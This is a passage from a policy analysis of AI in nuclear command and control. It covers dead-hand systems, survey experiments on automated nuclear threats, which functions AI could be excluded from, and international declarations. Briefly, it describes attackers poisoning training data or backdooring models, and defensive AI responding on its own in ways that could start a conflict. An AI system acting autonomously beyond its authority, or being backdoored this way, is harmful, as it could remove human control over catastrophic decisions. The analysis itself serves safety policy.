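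The Soviet government kept Perimeter secret, and the American public learned of it only in 1993, from Bruce Blair. A secret system can deter only adversaries whose spies have found out about it. But Perimeter could also have given Soviet leaders less reason to launch on an uncertain warning, if they trusted that retaliation would follow even if they were killed.

McGuire, the former State Department official, gave ChinaTalk a different explanation, that the Russians automated because they didn't trust their own people to use the weapons. That would make more sense if Perimeter had been fully automatic, but its last step depended on an official in a bunker.

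Viktor Yesin, who commanded Russia's missile forces in the 1990s, has said that Perimeter still works and that Russia has improved it. Public sources don't establish whether the improved version still needs a person in the bunker.

### The proposal for an American dead hand

In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), the American deterrence specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the United States might need an automated system of its own. They feared that new Russian and Chinese weapons would leave a president too little time to respond, and cited an estimate that a hypersonic cruise missile could arrive six minutes after launch. They considered three other remedies. The United States could build forces better able to survive a first strike, such as mobile missiles. It could plan to strike first if intelligence showed an imminent attack. Or it could place weapons near its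 adversaries' borders, so that they faced the same time pressure and had a reason to negotiate. Lowther and McGiffin saw drawbacks in all three and offered AI as a fourth option.

Under Lowther and McGiffin's proposal, the president would decide in advance how to respond to various kinds of attack. Software would detect an attack, choose the matching response and direct the forces to carry it out. They acknowledged that this would go well beyond Perimeter, because the system would itself assess the incoming attack. Perimeter would act only after a nuclear explosion and the loss of contact with the leadership. The proposed American system could fire on warning of an attack, while the president was still alive, so "dead hand" is a misleading name for it.

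Five years later they refined the idea in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks. In manual mode, the software would show the president the option closest to the choice made in peacetime, and in automatic mode it would carry out that option. During a crisis, the president could switch to automatic and tell the adversary so. Several algorithms of different designs would have to agree on each assessment, and a person would step in if they disagreed.

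But that safeguard weakens the threat. If an adversary could make one algorithm produce a different result, perhaps by jamming a sensor, the decision would return to a person with only a few minutes to make it.

In *Whither Skynet?* (2019), Luke O'Brien, an analyst of weapons of mass destruction, disputed the premise that the threat had changed. O'Brien pointed out that a hypersonic glide vehicle is slower than a ballistic missile over long distances, which gives leaders more warning, though less idea of where it will land. Cruise missiles fired from submarines are hard to detect, but they had threatened Washington since the Cold War. American missile submarines at sea would survive in any case.

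A cruise missile could still kill a president before any warning arrived. Lowther and McGiffin's system responds to warnings, so it would not help if the sensors missed the missile. Only a system triggered by the explosion could retaliate.

O'Brien also doubted that software could cope with the data available in a crisis. An adversary would try to feed false information to American sensors beforehand and would attack the sensors and networks once fighting began. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned a program that plays the board game Go at champion level, but a Go program always has complete and accurate information about the position of the pieces.

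O'Brien supported using AI in parts of the process, but only as an aid to the people deciding. He thought that automated sorting of intelligence could prevent failures like one in 1962, when the CIA had photographs of the Soviet cargo ship *Aleksandrovsk* loading at a base known to store nuclear warheads, and later unloading in Cuba. Its analysts did not connect the two until January 1963, after the missile crisis was over.

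In *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, Lowther (2019) complained that critics had turned the article into a straw man. He added that people expect AI to be perfect although humans make mistakes under stress and fall into groupthink. He wrote that nuclear safety had come from several layers of protection and that AI would need the same. This is a fair reply to anyone who would reject a system for a single possible error. But automatic mode removes one of those layers, the person who can stop a launch.

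### A survey of British politicians and the public

No government has openly tried to coerce another with an automated launch system, so Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea in surveys. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and President Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. The possible targets include Britain.

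In one version, Putin keeps control of the decision. In the other, he announces that Russia's AI systems will launch automatically if its early-warning systems detect NATO missiles or aircraft. British and American intelligence agencies confirm in both versions that he has given the order, and in the automated version they also confirm that the system is on.

The first survey, in September 2023, questioned 800 members of the British public. The second, in February 2024, questioned about 1,060 and used milder wording, which left out the statement that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. In October 2024, 117 members of parliament (MPs) answered a third survey with the milder wording. Each member of the public saw either the automated or the human-controlled threat, but the MPs saw both, in random order.

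| Effect of automating the threat | First public survey | Second public survey | MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO intervenes | 12.3 points higher | Higher | 39.1% against 38.5%; not significant |
| Support for intervening with missiles or aircraft | Lower; 20% were strongly opposed, against 10.9% | Lower, but not significant | 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | More than 13 points higher | Higher | 28.2% against 26.3%; not significant |

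A result is "not significant" if chance alone could easily have produced it. The nine-point drop among MPs is significant, with a *p*-value of about 0.02. If automation had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 2 per cent of the time. The true drop could plausibly be from about 1 to 17 points. But the MPs answered three questions, and if automation affected none of their answers, the chance of at least one *p*-value that low would be about 6 per cent.

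The MPs were less willing to intervene when the threat was automated, although they did not find it more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates, since nobody can bargain with a computer, or may have expected voters to accept an automated threat more readily as an excuse for backing down. The surveys tested neither explanation.

An earlier version of the paper, *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2025), shows that the wording of a threat mattered more to MPs than whether it was automated. The MPs also read a vaguer warning from Putin that did not mention nuclear use. On a seven-point scale of how much a threat deterred them from intervening, the explicit human-controlled threat scored 0.39 points higher than the vague one, and automation added another 0.18.

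The surveys are useful evidence of how people perceive such a threat, and the sample of MPs is valuable because politicians rarely take part in experiments. But the respondents had no classified briefings, no allies to consult and nothing at stake, and few MPs would take part in a real decision. The surveys also had Russia using the threat to protect a conquest, so they do not test whether a dead hand would deter a nuclear attack, which is what Lowther and McGiffin wanted it to do.

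Even in the first public survey, 42 to 47 per cent of respondents supported intervening. If a government intervened, Putin could back down from a threat he controlled himself, but a working automated system would fire. An automated threat that persuades only some people is therefore more dangerous than one a leader can withdraw.

### False alarms and bluffs

Schelling's second condition, that the adversary controls its own actions, is not met in a false alarm. Threatening an adversary does not stop a faulty sensor from reporting an attack. In the Estonian scenario, the Russian system might mistake a civilian aircraft for a NATO strike, and Britain could not prevent that by being cautious.

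Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of a deliberate nuclear attack is 1 in 1,000 a year while people control retaliation, and that an automated system would reduce it to zero. The system makes nuclear war less likely only if it launches by mistake less than once in 1,000 years. At the rate of serious American alarms in 1979 and 1980, about 2.7 a year, it would have to act wrongly on fewer than about one in 2,700. Switching it on only in crises would expose it to fewer alarms, but nobody knows how often it would err during a crisis.

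A system like Perimeter avoids most of this danger because it acts only after both an explosion and a loss of communications. It could still act by mistake if a nuclear accident or a terrorist bomb cut communications with the capital.

An automated threat also works only if the adversary believes that the system exists. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) notes that a state would be unlikely to share its source code, since an enemy might find a weakness in it. If automation makes threats more effective, leaders also have a reason to claim it falsely. A leader could install a real system with a secret off switch, and an adversary could not tell it from a system without one. The paper calls its survey effects "meaningful but modest", but respondents did not have to consider any of this, because the scenario told them that intelligence agencies had confirmed the threat.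 If people thought there was only a 30 per cent chance that the system was real, and the effect shrank in proportion, the 12.3-point rise would fall to about 4 points.

Schwartz and Horowitz reply that even a moderate chance that the system is real may make an adversary more cautious. That is plausible, but it also weakens the case for building the system. If a moderate chance of retaliation is enough to deter, a human leader who might retaliate already provides it. Schwartz and Horowitz advise NATO countries against automating their own launch decisions, whatever the coercive benefits.

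The danger would be greater still if both adversaries removed human judgement. Schelling borrows the legal idea of the "last clear chance" to avoid an accident, and advises a country to leave that chance to its opponent. If both sides have given it up, nobody can stop a war that starts by mistake.

### Delegation to surviving officers

A country that fears losing its leaders can arrange for other people to retaliate. Schwartz and Horowitz note that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority in various circumstances. O'Brien suggests mobile command posts, a presidential aircraft that can refuel in the air, and letters of last resort. In Britain, each prime minister already writes such a letter to the commander of every missile submarine, to be opened if the government has been destroyed. The prime minister may order retaliation or forbid it, and an attacker cannot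 know which.

People can commit themselves in advance without a machine. Schelling cites a 1949 Norwegian directive requiring officers to mobilise after an armed attack even without a government order, and to treat any order to stop as false. He thought such arrangements might help deter an attack but could be "quite dangerous".

Surviving officers might refuse to fire, but an attacker would have to count on nearly all of them refusing. If five submarine commanders each had an even chance of retaliating, and decided independently, the chance that at least one would retaliate would be about 97 per cent, far above the 1 per cent needed in the earlier example.

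Officers with the authority to fire might also fire when they should not. A government can reduce that risk by withholding the launch codes until communications with the leadership have failed and sensors have confirmed a nuclear explosion. The officers could still question the evidence, and a false missile warning alone could not release the codes.

Delegation is harder for a state that has few missiles, no submarines at sea, or a leader who does not trust the officers. Such a state has the strongest reason to want a dead hand. A North Korean law of 2022 provides for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command system, though it does not say whether people or software would carry it out. A dead hand does not require AI in the modern sense, since the Soviet Perimeter system relied on fixed rules.

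## How much of nuclear command the arguments would exclude

Lowther and McGiffin are almost alone in wanting software that could carry out a nuclear launch. Herbert Lin, a specialist in cyber policy at Stanford University, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) that nobody has seriously proposed giving a computer the launch decision. That overlooks Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode, although the president would have chosen the response in advance. Lin arranges the possible uses of AI in nuclear command on a scale from the launch order, where he considers AI absurd, to a word processor that completes an officer's phrases, which nobody objects to. The dispute over exclusion is about the uses in between.

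### The arguments applied to each function

The table shows how far each argument, if it is right, counts against AI in a particular function.

| Function | Ethics | Judgement | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering a launch | Fully | Fully | Fully |
| Generating options in a crisis | Fully | Fully | Partly |
| Assessing whether an attack is under way | Partly | Fully | Partly |
| Processing sensor data | Slightly | Partly | Partly |
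| Routing communications | No | Slightly | No |
| Cyber defence | No | Partly | Partly |
| Maintenance and training | No | Slightly | No |

A program that ordered a launch would act on moral premises its makers had fixed in advance. It would leave nobody to reject a false warning and give the leader no time to decide. A launch-only ban already covers this function.

Ranking a president's options in a crisis also requires putting values on lives and risks, and a leader short of time tends to settle on the first ideas offered. The time argument is weaker here because software that drafts options in minutes gives the president more time to compare them, unless planners respond by expecting an answer sooner.

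Peacetime planning is different because people have months to check the output. Lin considers AI less risky for choosing targets in advance than for choosing them in real time. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, would bar AI from both. He took this position in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, a July 2026 speech to the Nobel laureates' assembly at the Vatican. His position on targets is stronger. Planners can measure whether software has found a good flight path for a cruise missile, another use Lin mentions. But deciding that a rail junction near a city is worth a warhead means weighing lives against military advantage, and software can hide that judgment however long planners have to review the result.

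The judgement argument is strongest for attack assessment. Lin writes that in the false alarm of November 1979, a program that merged all the warning data would almost certainly have classified the simulated attack as real, because a realistic exercise contains everything a real attack would show. That is true of a program that received its data from the contaminated computer. A program connected directly to the satellites and radars would have found no missiles, as the officers did when they checked. The example therefore counts most against programs without independent access to the sensors.

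Designing software to detect whether a hot spot is a rocket plume involves few moral choices beyond setting the threshold for an alarm. Engineers can test the software on real launches, and officers can still judge for themselves if they see the underlying readings. If the program hides those readings, or labels six heat sources a "possible coordinated launch", it has begun to assess the attack. A designer can turn sensor processing into attack assessment by changing only what the screen shows.

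Choosing a route for an order involves no moral judgement about the order, and faster delivery doesn't reduce anyone's time to deliberate. Engineers can measure whether a message arrived intact. Rerouting could still drop a key person from the exchange, as Hays warned, but designers could reduce that danger with a fixed rule that a learned program may add paths but never remove one.

Cyber defence covers two different jobs. People can check the results of software that searches NC3 code for weaknesses before installation, because testers can see whether a reported flaw lets them in. Software that defends a live network is riskier. It might disconnect a radar feed that it wrongly flags as compromised, leaving officers without the data or an explanation. It could also start a conflict. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University warns, in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style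 safeguards for AI risks*, that one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity. The other side could mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before it understood what had happened.

The arguments for exclusion are weakest for maintenance. A program that predicts when a part will fail does no moral weighing, and its mistakes usually cause expense or delay. Using AI to model how warheads age also carries less operational risk, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, although a badly secured model could leak technical data about the weapons. Training needs more care than it seems to, since exercise data caused the false alarm of November 1979. The remedy is to keep exercise computers physically separate from live ones, whether or not they run AI.

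If all three arguments succeed, they exclude AI from the launch order and from most of the deliberation before it. In situation monitoring, they exclude programs that judge what an adversary intends, but not those that detect missiles and leave the readings visible. In planning, they exclude AI from choosing targets but not from calculating routes. They hardly apply to force management, which includes maintaining and supplying the forces and training their crews.

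### The case for a rule without exceptions

This test assumes that engineers and commanders can keep the functions apart. Supporters of total exclusion can deny this for four reasons that support one another.

An AI program can shape a decision before anyone asks it for a recommendation. In the imagined warning described earlier, the program selected and labeled the information shown to the president, which left the president little to decide. A rule that permits AI in the early steps but forbids it in the last one protects a decision that the early steps may already have settled.

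Boundaries also erode because each new use looks like a small extension of one that already works, and reviewers compare it with last year's system rather than the original. Suppose they approve any program that adds no more than one in a million to the yearly risk of an accidental launch. After 50 approvals, the programs may together have added one in 20,000, a total that nobody approved. Recent statements from STRATCOM suggest how fast the use of AI can grow. In 2024 General Cotton said that his command was exploring all possible technologies to modernise NC3. Kimball quotes his successor, Richard Correll, telling Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission".

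Components interact, too. A learned defence program might cut off a sensor that it flags as possibly compromised, and a fusion program might then overestimate how strongly the remaining data indicate an attack. Both programs could have passed their own tests. Mineiro put the number of NC3 programmes at more than 200. If ten of 200 contained learned software, 1,945 pairs would include at least one of the ten. Most of those pairs would never exchange data, but testers would have to find out which ones did.

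The last reason is that people find a simple rule easier to keep. Writing about poison gas in *Arms and Influence*, Schelling argued that "no gas" is clear to everyone, while "some gas" raises the question of how much, where and against whom. Similarly, an officer who wants to add a program to a nuclear command system would have to openly break a rule of "no AI", but under "no reckless AI" would only have to argue that the program isn't reckless.

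These reasons are strongest against letting the people who want the software approve it case by case. But the evidence for erosion is weaker than the argument needs. Correll was describing the analysis of large data streams, and a command can use AI widely without moving it closer to the launch order. People have also kept control of that order under pressure to automate it. Soviet planners considered a fully automatic Perimeter but kept a person in the bunker, and half a century of automatic signal processing in American missile warning has not led to automatic launch.

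### What a total ban would cost

Mineiro replied at the CSIS debate that AI is already part of nuclear command and control, which she called "just kind of a blanket fact". She is right under the broad legal definition she used, and excluding everything it covers would mean dismantling missile warning. Her reply is weaker against a demand to exclude only machine learning, because the long record of rule-based programs is no reason to trust learned software.

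A ban on all AI is also simple only if people agree on what AI means. Mineiro joked that the hundred or so people in the room probably had at least 200 definitions. The clearest workable rule would be "no learned software running in any certified NC3 component". An engineer can usually establish whether a program's parameters came from training, and the rule would not cover chip design or aircraft autopilots, which even Scharre accepts. It would still forbid some uses to which the three arguments do not apply.

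One drawback of excluding AI is weaker warning, and how much weaker depends on why false alarms happen. A better classifier might have prevented the alarm over Oregon in October 1979, and perhaps Petrov's, because in both cases the sensors detected something real and the system misidentified it. It would not have prevented the alarms of November 1979 and June 1980, because the data were already false when they reached the screens. Exclusion would therefore give up protection against misread sensor data, but little protection against corrupted data.

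The harm to cyber defence is harder to estimate, because AI helps both attackers and defenders. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), note that AI can strengthen cyber operations against NC3. A country that kept machine learning out of its defences would face attackers who used it. But according to the Federation of American Scientists memo, AI also gives attackers more to target. They could corrupt the training data, hide a backdoor in the model or feed it crafted inputs, and these attacks could be hard to detect in a large, opaque model. The best compromise is to let AI tools search a copy of the code on a separate network. A ban confined to certified components would allow this, but a ban on AI anywhere in nuclear command might not.

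A total ban would also remove tools that strengthen human control. Lin describes the Pentagon's Personnel Reliability Program, which continuously evaluates everyone who works with nuclear weapons for signs such as financial trouble, drug misuse or security violations. AI could flag records for a person to review. It could also help confirm identities at a weapons site, for example by recognising how someone walks. Both uses serve the "never" half of the always/never requirement, but a mistake could damage the "always" half by locking out an authorised crew in a crisis, so the crew would need another way in.

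Lin offers six conditions that make a use of AI less risky:

- Mistakes have small consequences.
- Companies already use something similar.
- People have time to review the output.
- Engineers can check the output against known facts.
- The rest of the system keeps working if the AI fails.
- Something independent of the AI can prevent the worst outcome.

Predictive maintenance meets all six conditions. Recommending a nuclear strike in a crisis meets almost none, although the president could fall back on the ready-made options in the nuclear football if the software failed. Missile detection falls in between. The stakes are enormous and time is short, but engineers can test the detection software on real launches, and radars may expose its mistakes a few minutes later.

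Lin says the six conditions can't be measured on a common scale, and advises policymakers to consider how many of them a use meets. That count can mislead. Communications routing meets at least three, because telephone companies do similar work, engineers can check delivery, and the system can fall back on sending an order by every channel. Yet one failure at the wrong moment could block a president's order or an instruction to call off an attack. Reviewers should use the size of the possible harm to decide how strictly to apply the other five conditions, rather than count it as one of six.

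### Influence from outside the nuclear system

Even a perfectly enforced ban would not prevent the "epistemic capture" that Shanahan fears from AI outside NC3. Kimball quotes Shanahan's earlier warning that merging data from many sources "may create false confidence in the information that is shaping leaders' situational awareness". The false report about the Chinese ship came from an analyst at Special Operations Command, and no rule about nuclear command would have covered that analyst.

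AI outside nuclear command could also provoke a nuclear crisis without supplying information to anyone. Lin imagines a program with authority to attack satellites that guide an enemy's conventional weapons. If those satellites also served the enemy's nuclear forces, its leaders might think the attack was meant to blind them before a nuclear strike.

Total exclusion is therefore both too broad and too narrow. It would bar a missile crew from using AI for maintenance but still allow a chatbot to help an analyst whose report reaches the president. Supporters could extend the ban to all intelligence and conventional operations, but that would amount to keeping AI out of the armed forces. They could also argue that closing one route by which AI could influence nuclear decisions is worthwhile even if others stay open, which is reasonable as long as nobody believes the president's information is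 then free of AI. The line between nuclear and conventional command is also becoming harder to draw, since Kimball reports that the Pentagon plans to integrate the two systems.

### What governments and campaigners have endorsed

The main texts differ in what they reserve for people.

| Text | What must stay under human control |
|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use |
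| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 | The execution of a president's decision, through "positive human actions" |
| UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, December 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI |
| Rome Declaration, July 2026 | The final decision to launch, and command, control and launch systems |

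None of the governments' own promises bars AI from warning or advice. The American posture review goes furthest, because it includes "informing" the president. But Lin points out that nobody has said whether "the loop" extends to assessing early-warning data. A fully automated chain from the satellites to a confident recommendation would satisfy the wording, so long as a president made the choice at the end. The United States, Britain and France made the same promise, in nearly the same words, in a joint paper they submitted in 2022 to the members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Britain's own policy promises human political control "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", which leaves room for AI.

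The United States has repeated its promise after a change of government. Its national report to the treaty's 2026 review conference, which Kimball quotes, says again that a human will stay in the loop for informing and executing the president's decisions. Su and colleagues found in October 2025 that Russia had no clear official position, but Russia's report of May 2026 says that human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons". India told a UN committee on 19 October 2026 that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

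American law does little to exclude AI from nuclear command and control. The section in the 2025 defence act is a statement of policy and does not cover warning or advice. In 2023 members of Congress introduced a bill to forbid spending federal money on launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system, but even that ban would have applied only to launch.

Mexico proposed the UN resolution on AI in nuclear command (Reaching Critical Will, *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*). The General Assembly's disarmament committee approved it on 6 November 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions (Arms Control Association, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The opponents were Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United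 States (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 2025). China, India and Pakistan abstained (RSIS, Singapore, 2026), so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

Three of those opponents had already promised human control in their joint paper, and the resolution's wording may explain part of the contradiction. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) opens by reaffirming that only the total elimination of nuclear weapons gives an absolute guarantee against their use. It calls for human control over whole systems, not only over actions critical to a decision, and urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies that put this control into practice. The resolution is not binding, and it assumes that some systems will contain AI.

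Some governments without nuclear weapons object to the principle of human control because it might make a human decision to use nuclear weapons look legitimate, their officials told SIPRI researchers in private. A sentence on the principle was dropped from the American-led Political Declaration on military AI in 2023 after such objections.

The Rome Declaration is the text that campaigners cite most, but it calls for less than many of them want. *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) reports that more than 200 people attended the assembly that produced it, including Nobel laureates, religious leaders, nuclear specialists and experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The treaty proposed in the declaration would prohibit only "reckless integration". The declaration also calls on nuclear-armed states to review how well their forces could withstand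 manipulation by AI, which they could do without removing any AI. Its preamble is broader, warning without qualification that AI in nuclear systems "leaves little time for, or even replaces, human judgement in a crisis". That sentence alone could support total exclusion. Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, quoted by Clarke, called the declaration a useful starting point whose value depends on governments turning its principles into rules.

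Even the 75 parties to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons have not asked for total exclusion. At a conference on 4 December 2026, they warned that AI in command and early-warning systems could raise the risks, and called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations* (2026) reports that all nine of those states boycotted the conference.

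The United States and China returned to the subject in September 2026, when Xi met President Donald Trump at the White House. According to the Chinese account of the meeting, "AI must be kept under human control". The American account described a channel for reporting incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with an exchange due by November. These arrangements include no verification or enforcement, according to an article in War on the Rocks (2026). The Chinese phrase is broader than the 2024 statement because it covers all AI, but it gives no more guidance on what software may do in a warning centre.

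### Three ways to set the line

An outright ban suits the launch order, where all three arguments apply and hardly anyone wants an exception. It could also cover software that ranks nuclear options in a crisis. Kimball proposes limited bans of this kind. He would keep AI out of the choice of targets and keep AI-assisted warning physically disconnected from launch authority, but he would not remove AI from warning. Su and colleagues think governments are unlikely to accept blanket bans because each hopes to gain an advantage from the technology.

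Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, argue that bans of this sort give a false sense of security, because a rule about who must approve an action does not limit how often the whole system fails. They would borrow from the regulation of civil nuclear power, where regulators can set a limit on risk and let designers choose how to meet it. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a benchmark that a large release of radioactive material should occur less than once in a million years of a reactor's operation. The commission illustrates the approach with the example of a parachute that must open above 5,000 feet, whether by ripcord or by an automatic device. For nuclear command, Saltini and Pan suggest keeping the risk of an accidental launch below one in ten million a year.

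Analysts would estimate that risk with an event tree, which follows a failure through each safeguard that might stop it. Saltini and Pan's example starts with a program that hallucinates a threat. The figures here are invented.

| Step | Officers check independently | Officers defer to the software |
|---|---|---|
| False threat data appear | 1 in 10 a year | 1 in 10 a year |
| Automatic checks miss them | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
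| Officers miss them | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 |
| The leader orders a launch | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Accidental launch | 1 in 100 million a year | 1 in 2 million a year |

The last row is the product of the steps above it. With independent officers, the risk from this path is well within the limit. If automation bias leads them to miss half the errors that reach them, the risk exceeds the limit fivefold with the same equipment. Analysts would then add the risks from all the other paths to a launch. A limit on the total answers the worry about erosion because it keeps planners from approving fifty small risks one at a time.

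The method's weakness is that such a low risk is hard to measure. If a system runs for *N* years without an accidental launch, statisticians can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the yearly risk is below about 3/*N*. Showing by experience that it is below one in ten million would take 30 million years. The nine nuclear-armed states have about 500 years of experience between them, which supports a limit of roughly one in 170. Any lower figure has to come from estimates of each step, and nobody can measure the decisive one, how often officers defer during a real crisis. Saltini and Pan concede that the method handles human and organisational factors poorly. They add that if governments found the risk impossible to quantify, trying would still show how little a promise of human control guarantees. It might also show that some older systems without any AI fail the test.

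Case-by-case review requires less precision. The Federation of American Scientists memo proposes a common American framework under which testers would measure how often a model invents facts, attack it as an adversary would, and watch operators use it when they are tired, distracted or under pressure. Reviewers could use Lin's six conditions to decide where to be strict. But under the memo's proposal, STRATCOM, the command that wants the software, would also help run the reviews. This approach is the most vulnerable to gradual weakening unless an independent body can refuse permission and keeps a running total of the risks.

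Governments can combine these approaches. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses numerical goals alongside fixed requirements and layers of independent safeguards. In nuclear command, governments could likewise ban automated launch and the use of AI to rank options in a crisis, estimate the risk of the warning system as a whole, and apply ordinary review to AI used in maintenance. Su and colleagues suggest a similar graded approach, modelled on the European Union's AI Act, which imposes heavier duties as the risk rises.

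### Why software limits are hard to verify

During the Cold War each superpower could count the other's silos and submarines from space. Lin argues that AI offers nothing comparable to count, because developers work indoors, mostly for civilian purposes, and nobody can tell what a computer is doing without seeing the code running on it. A government could also disguise the purpose of that code. He concludes that any agreement to limit AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable".

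Inspections would not solve the problem. A government that let foreign inspectors read its nuclear command software would be showing them how to attack it. Inspectors could confirm that a file matches the one the government declared, but technicians could replace the file after the inspectors left, or run another program on a machine the inspectors never saw. Inspectors also could not tell how a learned model will behave by reading its millions of numbers.

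In theory, total exclusion would make violations slightly easier to prove. Any trained model found in a warning centre would breach a ban on all learned software, whereas under a launch-only ban inspectors would have to work out what the model was for. But to confirm compliance with a total ban, inspectors would still have to search everything to show that no model was there. A launch-only ban is no easier to confirm from outside, as Perimeter's secrecy until 1993 illustrates.

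Verification matters less when a rule protects the country that follows it. A government that excludes an unreliable program from its own warning system reduces its risk of launching by mistake, whatever its adversary does. This is why Lin puts more hope in self-restraint than in treaties. The argument fails for a government that believes faster software would save its missiles from a first strike. That government would see restraint as a sacrifice and would want proof that others were making it too. Ending launch on warning would remove much of the motive for adopting faster software.

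Rules about conduct may be easier to monitor than rules about software. Su and colleagues point to the 1972 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union regulated how their ships and aircraft behaved near one another at sea, without limiting what either side built. In the US-China AI talks that Brookings and Tsinghua University have convened since 2019, Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposed that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command system. Jiang proposed a ban on autonomous attacks of that kind, a shared definition of meaningful human control and a military hotline for AI incidents. Neither the US nor the Chinese government has publicly endorsed these ideas.

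A victim could at least detect such an attack, but could not easily tell whether a person had ordered it. The hotline is meant to let one side tell the other that its software acted by accident. But the two countries already have a military crisis line, and Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University has questioned how useful it is. Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about a Chinese balloon in February 2023, and she writes that Beijing may need days to agree on a response. A new line for AI incidents could have the same delay.
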